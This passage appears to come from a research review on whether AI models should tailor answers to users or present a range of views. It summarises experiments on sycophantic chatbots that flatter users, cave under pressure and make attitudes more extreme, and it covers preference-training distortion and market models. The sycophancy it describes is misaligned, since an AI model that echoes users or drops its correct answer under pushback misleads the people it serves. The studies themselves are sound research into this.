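With a profile, recall of useful options fell by almost half, but the usefulness rating fell by only 0.1. The missing options may hardly have mattered, or the raters may not have noticed the omissions because they didn't know about those options. We can't tell which from the ratings, but they do suggest that some "irrelevant" details were welcome, since responses in that test scored higher with user information than without it.

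These raters were judging on behalf of other people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead had 87 people judge answers based on their own questions and memories. They did not consistently prefer the personalised answers, and they liked heavier personalisation less. Automatic judges chose personalised answers more often than the users did, so a developer who relies on them will probably personalise too much.

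Invented profiles can exaggerate the effects in a different way. A PRISK profile fills in all ten attributes, while a real system may know only a user's job and a few of her hobbies. The profile is also attached to the user's own message, which a model could reasonably take as a request to use it. Results like these show what a model may do when it has a lot of personal information, but not how often real users get a narrowed or slanted answer.

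Even when a user has stated a preference, the system may leave out more than that preference covers. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), stored preferences led models to drop information that was critical to a decision, usually without any sign to the user. Someone who once asked for short answers probably didn't want the system to omit a warning about a medicine. A tester can check for this by showing users the omitted material and asking whether they would have wanted it. If they would, the system has narrowed the answer further than they asked.

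## How each kind of answer changes what people believe

An answer that echoes a user's views does little damage if she would have kept the same beliefs without it. To find out whether such answers matter, researchers have to measure people's beliefs or decisions, not just the model's answers.

Most of their experiments test agreeable chatbots, which are only a proxy for tailored ones. A chatbot can flatter someone it knows nothing about, while a well-tailored one might advise a user against moving house alone because it knows she has a bad back. The experiments are still useful because they test one of the main risks of tailoring, that each user hears mostly her own side.

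### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while those with a disagreeable one made them less so. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

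The researchers traced the more extreme attitudes to one-sided facts and the enjoyment of the conversation to validation. If they are right, a tailored answer with one-sided facts would still change beliefs after a developer removed the compliments, and a warm answer could include the other side's facts.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma posted on Reddit by someone whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored on seven-point scales after endorsing replies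 than after critical ones.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, style of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% of the letters contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

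People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when the same reply had a human's name on it, but it changed their judgment just as much. Whether the reply's style was friendly or machine-like also made no significant difference to their judgment.

These experiments compare flattering chatbots with critical ones, so they show that the two have different effects, but not how much either one changed people's views. Suppose a woman who uses no chatbot would rate herself 5 out of 7 for being in the right. If a critical chatbot lowers her rating to 4 and a flattering one leaves it at 5, the experiment records a one-point effect even though the flattery changed nothing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and report that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

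### How agreement can mislead a perfect reasoner

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove that a chatbot's agreement can mislead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly, if she doesn't know how the chatbot chose that evidence.

Their experiment uses a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule. The true rule is "three even numbers", but a natural first guess is "even numbers going up by two". If the chatbot responds to that guess with 8-10-12, the new example fits both rules, so it doesn't show the user that her guess is wrong.

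She becomes more confident in the wrong rule. Suppose the numbers go no higher than 20. The broad rule, any three even numbers, allows 1,000 sequences, counting those with repeats. The narrow rule, even numbers that go up by two, allows only eight. A sequence such as 8-10-12 therefore has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. If she began 80% sure of the narrow rule, which is odds of 4 to 1, seeing that sequence should multiply her odds by 125. She would then be 99.8% sure of the wrong rule, even though the chatbot has shown her only valid examples.

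The general result uses Bayes' rule. If p(h) is the user's belief in hypothesis h before she sees example d, her new belief is

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d), where p(d) = Σ p(d | h*) p(h*).

Now suppose she states a guess h*, picking each hypothesis as often as she believes it, and the chatbot draws its example from p(d | h*). The overall chance of seeing d is then the same p(d) that appears in the formula. Averaged over all the possible examples, her new belief is

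Σ p(d) × p(d | h) p(h) / p(d) = p(h) Σ p(d | h) = p(h).

Average belief therefore stays exactly where it started, but each person becomes more certain of her own guess because she keeps seeing examples that fit it. Of 100 people who begin 80% sure of the narrow rule, about 80 state that rule and become almost certain of it, while about 20 state the broad rule and become almost certain of that. If the chatbot had ignored their guesses and drawn its examples from the true rule, more than 99% of them would have ruled out the narrow rule, and nearly everyone would have found the answer.

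Batista and Griffiths then tested this on 557 people, who each saw three sequences and, after each one, made a guess and said how confident they were. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the second and third sequences.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
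| No instruction about examples, but told to flatter | 11.8% | – |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as users of the ordinary chatbot, and three and a half times as often as people whose examples fitted their guess. The comparison with the ordinary chatbot is more worrying because nobody had instructed that chatbot to agree with anyone. More people dropped out of the random group, but too few to explain a gap this large.

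Random examples also did better than examples chosen to contradict the user, probably because an example like 2-8-14 refutes "going up by two" but still fits another narrow guess, such as "even numbers in rising order". A fair sample of the evidence rules out many wrong ideas at once. This is a reason for a system that presents a range of views not to build its answer around what the user said, even by listing objections to it.

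The puzzle is abstract, and people don't care much about the answer. They start with stronger opinions when discussing abortion or a quarrel with a sister, and Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the effect would be weaker or stronger in such cases.

### When flattering advice brings people closer together

In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), agreeable chatbots brought people's views closer together. Theory and other experiments so far suggest that such chatbots should drive people apart, each towards the view they already held. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result of the experiment, and 82.3% expected people to move apart.

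In the experiment, 1,510 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided immediately or spent about three minutes discussing the decision with an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more agreeable.

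The ordinary chatbot mostly argued for the user's initial leaning (62% of the arguments it raised), but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average without a chatbot and by 0.81 after talking to the ordinary one, a reduction of about a fifth. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, though in most of them the change was too small to rule out chance. With the more agreeable chatbot, which argued for the user's side 77% of the time, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

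Part of the narrowing may be an artefact of three yes-or-no decisions, where people who already lean one way can only move the other way. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about these decisions instead of the decisions themselves, the average effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations, still clearly different from zero.

Whether the narrowing is good depends on the decision. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors, so they were probably moving towards the truth. Other questions, such as how much to give a stranger, have no correct answer. If people's choices on these questions converge, they may have heard considerations they had missed, or the chatbot may have pulled everybody towards its own default. Participants felt more sure of their choices afterwards, but they might have felt that either way.

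### How these results can all hold

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. The only comparison they nearly share is between more flattery and less, and both found that more flattery left people closer to their original beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, only from chatbots explicitly told to agree or disagree.

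The amount of new information matters too. In the 30 decisions, more than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and people moved further from their leaning when a greater share of the arguments opposed it or when the chatbot stated more facts. In the number puzzle, an example that fits the user's guess gives her no reason to change her mind. Asking about a quarrel is probably more like the puzzle, since the chatbot has heard only one side.

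Another explanation, from Conlon and Schwardmann, is that people expect flattery and discount it. A user who knows that her chatbot always makes her plans sound 20% better than they are can correct for this and still learn from its answers. She is misled only when it flatters her more than she expects. This would explain why the extra-agreeable version did less to bring people's views together, and why people who use AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than less frequent users. It also fits the Bayesian proof, which assumes that the user believes the chatbot's examples are a fair sample.

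Some evidence contradicts the discounting theory. People in Rathje and colleagues' experiments thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased, so they would not have discounted the answers for bias. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Perhaps people have learned to discount praise for an investment plan but not support in an argument with a friend, though no experiment covered here tests that directly.

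For developers, it matters in practice whether a tailored answer still includes unwelcome information. An answer that includes it may improve a user's decision despite the friendly slant, while one that omits it doesn't help her decide and may make her more confident. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that the results may be worse for questions tied to people's identity, such as politics, than for the 30 decisions they studied.

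### The gap between accuracy and approval

Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, so it matters whether people rate highly the answers that serve them well. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. Another was told to be mildly agreeable, a third to be strongly agreeable, and the fourth had no special instructions.

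In one study, 200 people each discussed content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four versions. The table gives the share of these discussions in which people changed their opinion, moved away from neutral or became less confident. Its first column comes from a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions.

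| Version | Correct after pressure | Opinion changed | Opinion strengthened | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The objective version was the most accurate but got the worst ratings. On five-point scales, people gave it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. They also found it the least respectful. People changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they saw. The objective version seems to have made more people doubt themselves, but that result is borderline after accounting for the number of tests.

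In a second study, 198 people wrote two complaint emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. People made longer additions after feedback from the objective version than from the mildly agreeable one, about 15 words compared with 7, but the final emails, which an AI model graded, showed no detectable difference in quality. The task may have been too easy to reveal one.

The "gap" in the title is easy to overinterpret. People rated conversations about policy, where there was no correct answer, and the accuracy scores come from other questions, so nobody chose a false answer over a true one. The objective version may also have been blunter, and Naveed and Fain can't separate people's dislike of disagreement from their dislike of how it was expressed. A score near 3.7 out of 5 also doesn't suggest that people rejected the objective version.

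Other experiments suggest that approval stops rising once a chatbot is agreeable enough. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version and the two agreeable ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-agreeable chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. But Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality than critical ones, and were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have a reason not to make a chatbot more critical, but little reason to make it extremely flattering.

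### A chatbot that knows its user

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation. They gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some participants read a fixed statement against their view. Others debated for at least ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that argued against them. The chatbot had either no information about the participant or a profile that included their age, education, occupation, a one-sentence self-description, and the opinion they had just written down.

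Opinions moved by an average of 0.75 points on a five-point scale after the fixed statement, 0.87 after the standard chatbot and 0.93 after the personalised one. Neither chatbot's effect differed significantly from the statement's. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts. They also note that six people in the personalised group and one in the standard group swapped sides with the chatbot, but these counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. With about 83 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about half a point or more between the two chatbots, and the difference it found was 0.06 points.

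The chatbots' positions changed far more than the participants' did. On average, the chatbots ended 1.2 to 1.5 points closer to the participant's view, and participants greatly underestimated this shift. A user might therefore think she has persuaded an independent opponent when the chatbot has only given way to her.

This chatbot used its profile of each person to try to change their views, whereas the usual worry is that tailoring confirms people's views. The experiment is therefore better evidence about targeted persuasion than about a chatbot that remembers its user's politics and answers accordingly. The *PRISM-X* experiment is more relevant to satisfaction, and it found that tailoring to the individual added little.

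### Hearing from more than one side

A system that presents a range of views can say who holds each one, and Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* that this affects readers. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

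The baseline was a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with her, which is roughly what a tailored political answer would do. Compared with this baseline, talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with her reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties by 11%, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other side. A chatbot from her own party that disagreed with her reduced the gap by about 7%, but mainly because people felt cooler towards their own side. People found these surprising conversations less satisfying. When the researchers surveyed them again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

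Participants' own positions did not shift detectably in any version, even though two of the chatbots argued with them. This seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' finding that agreement and disagreement shift attitudes in opposite directions. But the conversations were short and civil, and people rated their agreement with a summary of their own statement, which many probably endorsed strongly from the start. An answer about car-free streets that mentions conservative supporters and liberal opponents might improve readers' opinions of each other without changing their views on the policy.

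*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared separate AI representatives with a single AI. Each of the 746 American participants went through three ways of dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities, on a different topic each time. In the first, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued on her behalf in a discussion with four other agents, while another AI drafted the resulting budget. In the second, a single AI interviewed her, took account of four mock interviews, and wrote the budget. In the third, she joined the discussion herself.

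| Process | Satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|
| Taking part directly | 7.6 |
| Represented by her own agent | 6.9 |
| Single AI | 6.1 |

People also thought the separate agents were fairer than the single AI, and about as fair as taking part themselves. Those who liked having an agent often said it had represented them accurately, but one critic wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Participants changed their own preferred budgets slightly less when an agent took part for them (13.9 percentage points on average) than when they took part directly (15.4 points).

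The result suggests that people like to have their view argued separately before someone merges it with others. This gives some support for keeping views distinct in an answer, but the participants were contributing to a decision, not reading an answer to their own question. In addition, the other members of each discussion were AI agents playing invented people, so nobody had to compromise with a real opponent.

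### Comparing the designs directly

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to get a tailored answer, a range of answers or an answer drawn in proportion to a population's views, and then compared their beliefs. Each covers part of that comparison. Jiang and colleagues tested a personalised chatbot against a standard one, and Anthis and colleagues tested separate voices against a merged one. Stray and colleagues measured how much people approved of balanced and one-sided answers, but approval doesn't show what readers learned. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy is running an experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy and whether developers can tune it for each user, which would bring research on flattery closer to research on tailoring.

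These experiments provide less evidence about matching the distribution than about the other designs. The random examples in the number puzzle resemble it, because the chatbot drew them without regard to the user's guess. But the chatbot drew them from the true rule, while a system that matches a population draws from what people believe, which may be false. A user of such a system would also normally see one draw instead of a series.

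A developer could run the missing comparison on a question like car-free streets. Residents would state their view, receive one of the three kinds of answer, and then decide how they would vote. The developer would need to record their vote, how long they took to decide, how much they trusted the answer, whether they got the facts right, and whether they could explain the opposing view in terms its supporters would accept. A range of answers might help people explain the opposing view but make them take longer to decide.

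Such an experiment needs about 400 people per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two designs. It needs roughly four times as many to detect whether one design narrows the gap between supporters and opponents by 0.2 standard deviations more than another, unless each person answers several questions, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did. It should also test people again after a month, because most of the effects that Kim and colleagues measured had gone by then.

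## Choosing between the three designs

No experiment has compared the three designs on the same readers, so a developer has to choose by reasoning about the question, the user and the use. Answering the six questions below will settle most cases. The first three come first because their answers can rule out a design, however well it works otherwise. The other three involve trade-offs.

1. Is the matter factual? If evidence settles it, everyone gets the same answer. In a mixed question this applies to the factual part, and the remaining questions apply to the rest.
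2. Will the answer bind other people? Someone deciding how to vote, or writing a holiday policy for her staff, is choosing for others too, and needs to know what they want and why. This favours presenting the range of views.
3. Does the use need common ground? Pupils in a class or members of a citizens' assembly will discuss what they have read, which is harder if each has read something different. They should all get the same range.
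4. How well does the system know the user? A preference she has stated is good evidence, a guess from her past chats is weaker, and a label such as her age is weaker still.
5. What does an error cost? A bad film suggestion wastes an evening. A wrong guess about whether a dying patient wants more treatment could be irreversible, so the system should ask.
6. How much will the user read? Someone writing an essay will read six views, while someone asking in passing may not finish two.

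| Request | What decides it | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Which film should I watch tonight? | It binds nobody, and a bad guess is cheap | Tailoring |
| How strict should I be with my teenager? | It binds the teenager, and the system has heard one side | A short range, then questions about the case |
| How should I vote on car-free streets? | It binds the whole city | The range, with survey figures |
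| How would residents answer this draft survey question? | The aim is to estimate shares | Matching the distribution |
| Can I take this painkiller? | It is factual, and an error could be dangerous | A question back, then one answer |

### The car-free streets calculation

To put numbers on the trade-off in the last three questions, suppose again that 50% of residents hold view A, 30% hold B and 20% hold C, and count a user as satisfied if the answer contains her view.

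| Answer | Value |
|---|---|
| Always the most popular view | 0.50 |
| One view drawn at random from the population | 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 |
| The view the system infers for this user | q |
| All three views | 1 − c |

Here q is the share of users whose view the system infers correctly, and c is the burden of reading the full list. If c is 0.1, reading the list is as bad for a user as a one-in-ten chance of getting an answer that leaves out her view.

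Tailoring beats the random draw when q is above 38% and beats the majority answer when q is above 50%. It beats the full list only when q is above 1 − c, which is 90% if c is 0.1. The best systems in the PRISM tests correctly predicted which of two responses a user preferred about two-thirds of the time. That is a different task, so the result doesn't give a value for q, but it gives no reason to expect a model to reach 90% by guessing.

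The random draw can never beat the majority answer on this measure, because its score is an average of the shares and so can't exceed the largest share. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey on reducing income inequality in which the answers split 55/20/15/10. With that split, the majority answer satisfies 55% of people and a random draw satisfies 37.5%.

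The cost of errors raises the bar for tailoring. If a wrongly tailored answer does harm e, on the same scale, tailoring is worth q − (1 − q)e, and it beats the list when

q > (1 − c + e) / (1 + e).

With c at 0.2, the threshold is 80% if a wrong guess does no harm beyond leaving out the user's view. It rises to 90% if e is 1 and to 95% if e is 3.

Another option is to shorten the list by dropping C, which would satisfy 80% of residents and save everyone the time it takes to read a third view. On this measure, dropping C is worthwhile only if the time saved is worth more than 0.2. Even then, C supporters would bear the whole loss so that everyone could save a few seconds.

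An average q can hide the same kind of unfairness, because a system may capture some people's preferences much more accurately than others'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in training data that an AI labelled by guessing people's preferences from their profiles. Its method collects human labels where the AI's guesses are probably worst, and gives extra weight to people whom the data represents poorly. In one setting, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone whose preferences the data captures with a score of 0.7 as for someone with a score of 0.9. Replacing 20% of the AI's labels this way closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. The people in those training experiments were synthetic personas, so the gain for real users may differ.

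### What the calculation leaves out

The measure doesn't account for whether an answer is true. Someone who denies that human activity warms the climate counts as satisfied when an answer repeats the denial, so the calculation makes sense only for the parts of a question that evidence can't settle.

It also does not measure whether residents learn anything. If a resident tells the system that she supports A, q is close to 1, and an answer that repeats A to her gets nearly full marks although she has learned nothing. Agreeable chatbots left people more certain of what they already thought, and the measure would count those conversations as successes. Like coverage scores, it provides no information about undecided residents.

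The measure also leaves out effects on other people. If a driver reads only the case against closing streets and votes against it, the result also affects the parent whose child walks to school. And the measure counts everyone equally, whether the closure would mildly annoy a resident or stop her from driving her disabled father to hospital.

### When comparisons hide how much people care

Preference training has the same trouble with strength of feeling, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* calculates how much damage this can do. In its model, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response, and her picks follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with her utilities multiplied by β as the scores. A higher β makes her picks follow her utilities more reliably. If β is 5, a user who gets 1 from x and 0 from y picks x 99% of the time, but if x gives her only 0.1 more than y, she picks it 62%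 of the time.

Distortion is the highest average utility that any single policy could give users, divided by the average utility that the trained model gives them, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

The proof builds a population whose comparisons carry no information. Suppose 20% of residents get a utility of 1 from a plan with door-to-door transport and nothing from any other plan. The other 80% get 0.1 from every plan except that one. With β at 5, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, and every comparison comes out about 50–50. The transport plan gives residents an average utility of 0.20 and each rival gives 0.08, but a developer who has only the comparisons can't tell which plan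 is best. If there are many plans, a guess will almost certainly be wrong.

Some methods do as well as this limit allows. One is Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons, rather than scoring each response. Its distortion never exceeds the limit. Ordinary preference training can do worse. If nothing holds the model near its starting point, the paper proves that the distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 6.4 when β is 5. With a constraint on how far the model may drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

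The exponential case requires a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the model can produce. Suppose raters nearly always compare responses a and b with a third, c, which the model can hardly ever produce. A small minority loves b, while a large majority gets a little value from a. The minority's choices can make b beat c slightly more often than a does, and raters hardly ever compare a and b directly. Training then pushes the model towards b, although a would give users far more value on average.

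*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defended preference training as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab, one of the original researchers, is a co-author. The paper analysed a version of preference training that caps the reward scores before training the model. If both responses in every comparison come from the starting model, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β. Developers can therefore avoid the worst case by collecting comparisons of responses that the model is likely to give.

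A model can do well on average without being pluralistic. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that NLHF, like ordinary preference training, always favours the larger of two nearly equal groups.

Tailoring answers to the user can do better than treating everyone alike. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two equally common types of user. The types prefer different responses, and each user gets 1 from the preferred response and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike averages 0.5, while one that identifies each user's type and answers accordingly averages 1.

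Their method, GLHF, uses one comparison per user and a list of groups that may overlap, such as parents and people over 60. With enough data, it keeps distortion within the limit for every group at once, measuring each group's distortion against the best single policy for that group. The guarantee becomes much stronger when a group's members share a favourite. But if the groups are unrelated to people's preferences, tailoring can't improve on the worst case, which is the formal version of the warning about labels.

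They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate comparisons. For the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF. Keeping an even random mix of the four coffees scored 1.12, better than training one policy for everybody, because that training raised the overall average but left several groups worse off. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different personas. GLHF scored 1.07, NLHF 1.36 and the even mix 1.74. The mix did badly partly because two of the six answers were false, which made variety harmful in a way it wasn't with the coffees, where the choice was a matter of taste.

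All of these results assume that people's utilities can be compared on one scale. The bounds describe the worst case, so they don't predict how today's chatbots perform.

### Tailoring when providers compete

So far we have assumed that the developer wants to serve users. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when AI companies have their own interests, as a drug manufacturer would if it offered doctors a diagnostic chatbot.

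The paper models the market as a game. Each company commits to a policy for how its AI will converse. Each user then picks the company that serves her best, talks to its AI and acts on what she learns. In the personalised game, a company can commit to a different policy for each user. In the anonymous game, it commits to one public policy for everyone, as with a model that anyone can download.

The main result rests on a condition called Weak Market Alignment. Let F_ji be company j's stake in what user i does. The company's payoff must be a weighted sum of its stakes in the separate users, and each user's utility must be approximately

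u_i = w_1i F_1i + w_2i F_2i + … + constant,

with no negative weights. No company has to share the user's goals, but anything that makes her better off must also benefit at least one company through its stake in her.

Under this condition, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium of the personalised game as she would with a perfectly aligned AI that knew only what all the companies know. Otherwise, switching her to that AI's policy would raise her utility and therefore some company's payoff from her. That company would then offer her the policy, since it could do so without changing anything for its other users.

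The anonymous game can fail badly under the same condition. In a medical version of the researchers' example, two companies know which of 100 treatments works, but two patients with the same illness don't. Each patient gets a payoff of 1 from the right treatment, 0.05 from doing nothing and 0 from a wrong treatment. Company 1 earns 1/3 if patient 1 finds the right treatment and 2/3 if patient 2 does nothing. Company 2's interests are the reverse.

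If each company must use one public policy, both can stay silent and earn 2/3 each, because a company that revealed the treatment would inform both patients and earn only 1/3. The patients then do nothing and get 0.05. If the companies can tailor what they tell each patient, company 1 tells patient 1 about the treatment and company 2 tells patient 2. Both patients get 1, and each company earns 1/3, less than if both had stayed silent.

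Strong Market Alignment is a stricter condition, in which some companies' payoffs are weighted sums of the users' utilities. If it holds and those companies can reveal everything they know, each user again does nearly as well as with an aligned AI, even without tailoring. But a new user can break this guarantee. In one example, an existing user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3 when a newcomer arrives whom the company wants to keep uninformed. In the personalised game, existing users keep their guarantee when someone new arrives.

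Collina and colleagues checked the conditions on American survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. Combinations of models approximated the groups' preferences better than any single model did, and adding models improved the match. Very conservative respondents were the hardest ideological group to match. The error for the strict condition was about 30% to 40% larger than for the weak one. But the models weren't competing for users, and the check used average errors, while the theorems require worst-case ones.

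The assumptions about users are more doubtful. Users must be able to tell which AI serves them best and be free to choose it. People in the flattery experiments thought agreeable chatbots were unbiased, so a company might win users over with praise instead of information. Users may also be reluctant to leave a chatbot that has years of memories of them. In this game, each user's utility depends only on her own action. That fits a choice of treatment reasonably well, but a vote on car-free streets affects everyone, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

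### Uniform, random and personalised advice in a research community

A community can benefit from variety in ways its individual members don't notice. If every laboratory follows the same good advice, nobody may find the better method that the advice leaves out. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated this in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* with communities of 100 researchers, running each setting 1,000 times.

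Each researcher makes 20 yes-or-no choices about method, and the value of one choice depends on several others. In each round she copies a more successful colleague, tries changing one choice in her own specialism, or asks an AI. The AI can advise on only ten of the choices, those suited to computation. The simulation compared three kinds of advice:

- Uniform advice gives everyone the ten computational choices of the most successful researcher.
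- Randomised advice gives the ten choices of someone picked at random from the top tenth.
- Personalised advice names the single change among the ten that would most improve this researcher's own work.

Uniform advice helped when researchers used the AI in moderation and the computational choices were largely independent of the rest of the problem. When the two were closely linked, the advice brought little benefit, and heavy use did harm. Uniform advice reduced the variety of methods by 25% on average. Early results improved even in communities that ended up worse off because everyone settled too soon on a decent method.

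Randomised advice helped under the same narrow conditions as uniform advice. Its variety didn't help a researcher if the borrowed choices didn't fit the rest of her work. Personalised advice helped across all kinds of problem, and at low rates of use it kept methods as varied as they were without AI, or slightly more so. But when the two halves were fully independent, randomised advice did slightly better, because the personalised AI led each researcher to the nearest decent solution, where she could get stuck.

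The personalised AI had two advantages over the uniform one. It suggested small changes, and it took account of the researcher's other choices. To separate their effects, Fazelpour and colleagues tried a version that copied all ten choices from the colleague whose choices would suit the researcher best. This version also did much better than uniform advice, so fitting the advice to her situation was an important part of the benefit.

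This is good evidence for tailoring answers to people's circumstances, but hardly any for tailoring them to people's opinions. The simulated AI knows each researcher's methods perfectly and can predict the effect of any change. A version that sometimes suggested a random change did slightly worse, but the overall pattern was the same. The researchers also see at once whether advice has worked, and they have no beliefs that the AI could flatter. Fazelpour and colleagues cite polarisation and confirmation bias as risks the simulation leaves out, and warn against reading it as an endorsement of personalisation. The randomised advice also differs from matching a population's views, because it draws only on the most successful tenth.

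### Combining the designs

A developer can combine the designs in one answer. For a question like the one about car-free streets, a sensible default has three parts. The system first gives everyone the same facts, including what closures have done to traffic elsewhere and how certain the estimates are. It then describes the main positions in a sentence or two each, with survey figures if they exist. Finally, it offers to go further if the user says what matters to her. If she mentions her father's hospital visits, it can explain how exemptions usually work and which details of the city's plan to check.

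Showing the positions before tailoring the answer makes errors easier to repair, because a user who has seen them can fix a wrong guess with one correction. If the system tailors first and guesses wrong, she may never find out that her own view was an option.

Another combination applies the threshold from the calculation to each user separately, tailoring the answer when the system is confident enough of that user's views and giving the full list when it isn't. Suppose c is 0.2, and the system infers the views of half its users with 95% accuracy and the rest with 50%. Tailoring for everyone is worth 0.725 on average, and giving everyone the list is worth 0.8. Tailoring for the first half and giving the rest the list is worth 0.875. This works only if the system can identify the users whose views it infers accurately, and it suits questions such as which film to watch better than questions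 whose answers bind other people.

In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further and let the user work through the disagreement. They argue that an ordinary assistant hides the decisions behind its answer, a personalised one echoes ideas it predicts the user will like, and a pluralistic one lists answers without explaining why they differ. Their system shows the decisions that separate the answers. For the question "Should we fear death?", the first decision might be whether death is total annihilation or a transition to something else. The user picks an option at each decision until she reaches an answer. She can go back and choose differently, or trace two answers to the decision where they diverge.

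A model generates these decisions, checks that the options are distinct and that none is missing, and fixes any that fail. The researchers tuned the checks with an expert in each subject. For car-free streets, one decision might be whether any plan must guarantee access for people who can't walk far. The method could also reduce how much people have to read, since three yes-or-no decisions can separate up to eight answers. However, whoever words the decisions has a lot of influence over which answer people reach.

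Fifteen people used the system for philosophy, for poetry, or to write rules for how an AI should respond to controversial requests. They said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore alternatives. But they had already done the same task with a more ordinary method, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer on it. The study also can't show whether people who hadn't volunteered for such a task would bother to work through the decisions.

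A simpler proposal is to show several AI characters side by side, each with its own perspective. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, argue that this would make users compare views instead of accepting one polished answer. Their paper reviews other research and doesn't test the idea. They also cite evidence that a chatbot can drift from an assigned character within about eight turns, so the characters might sound increasingly alike in a long conversation.

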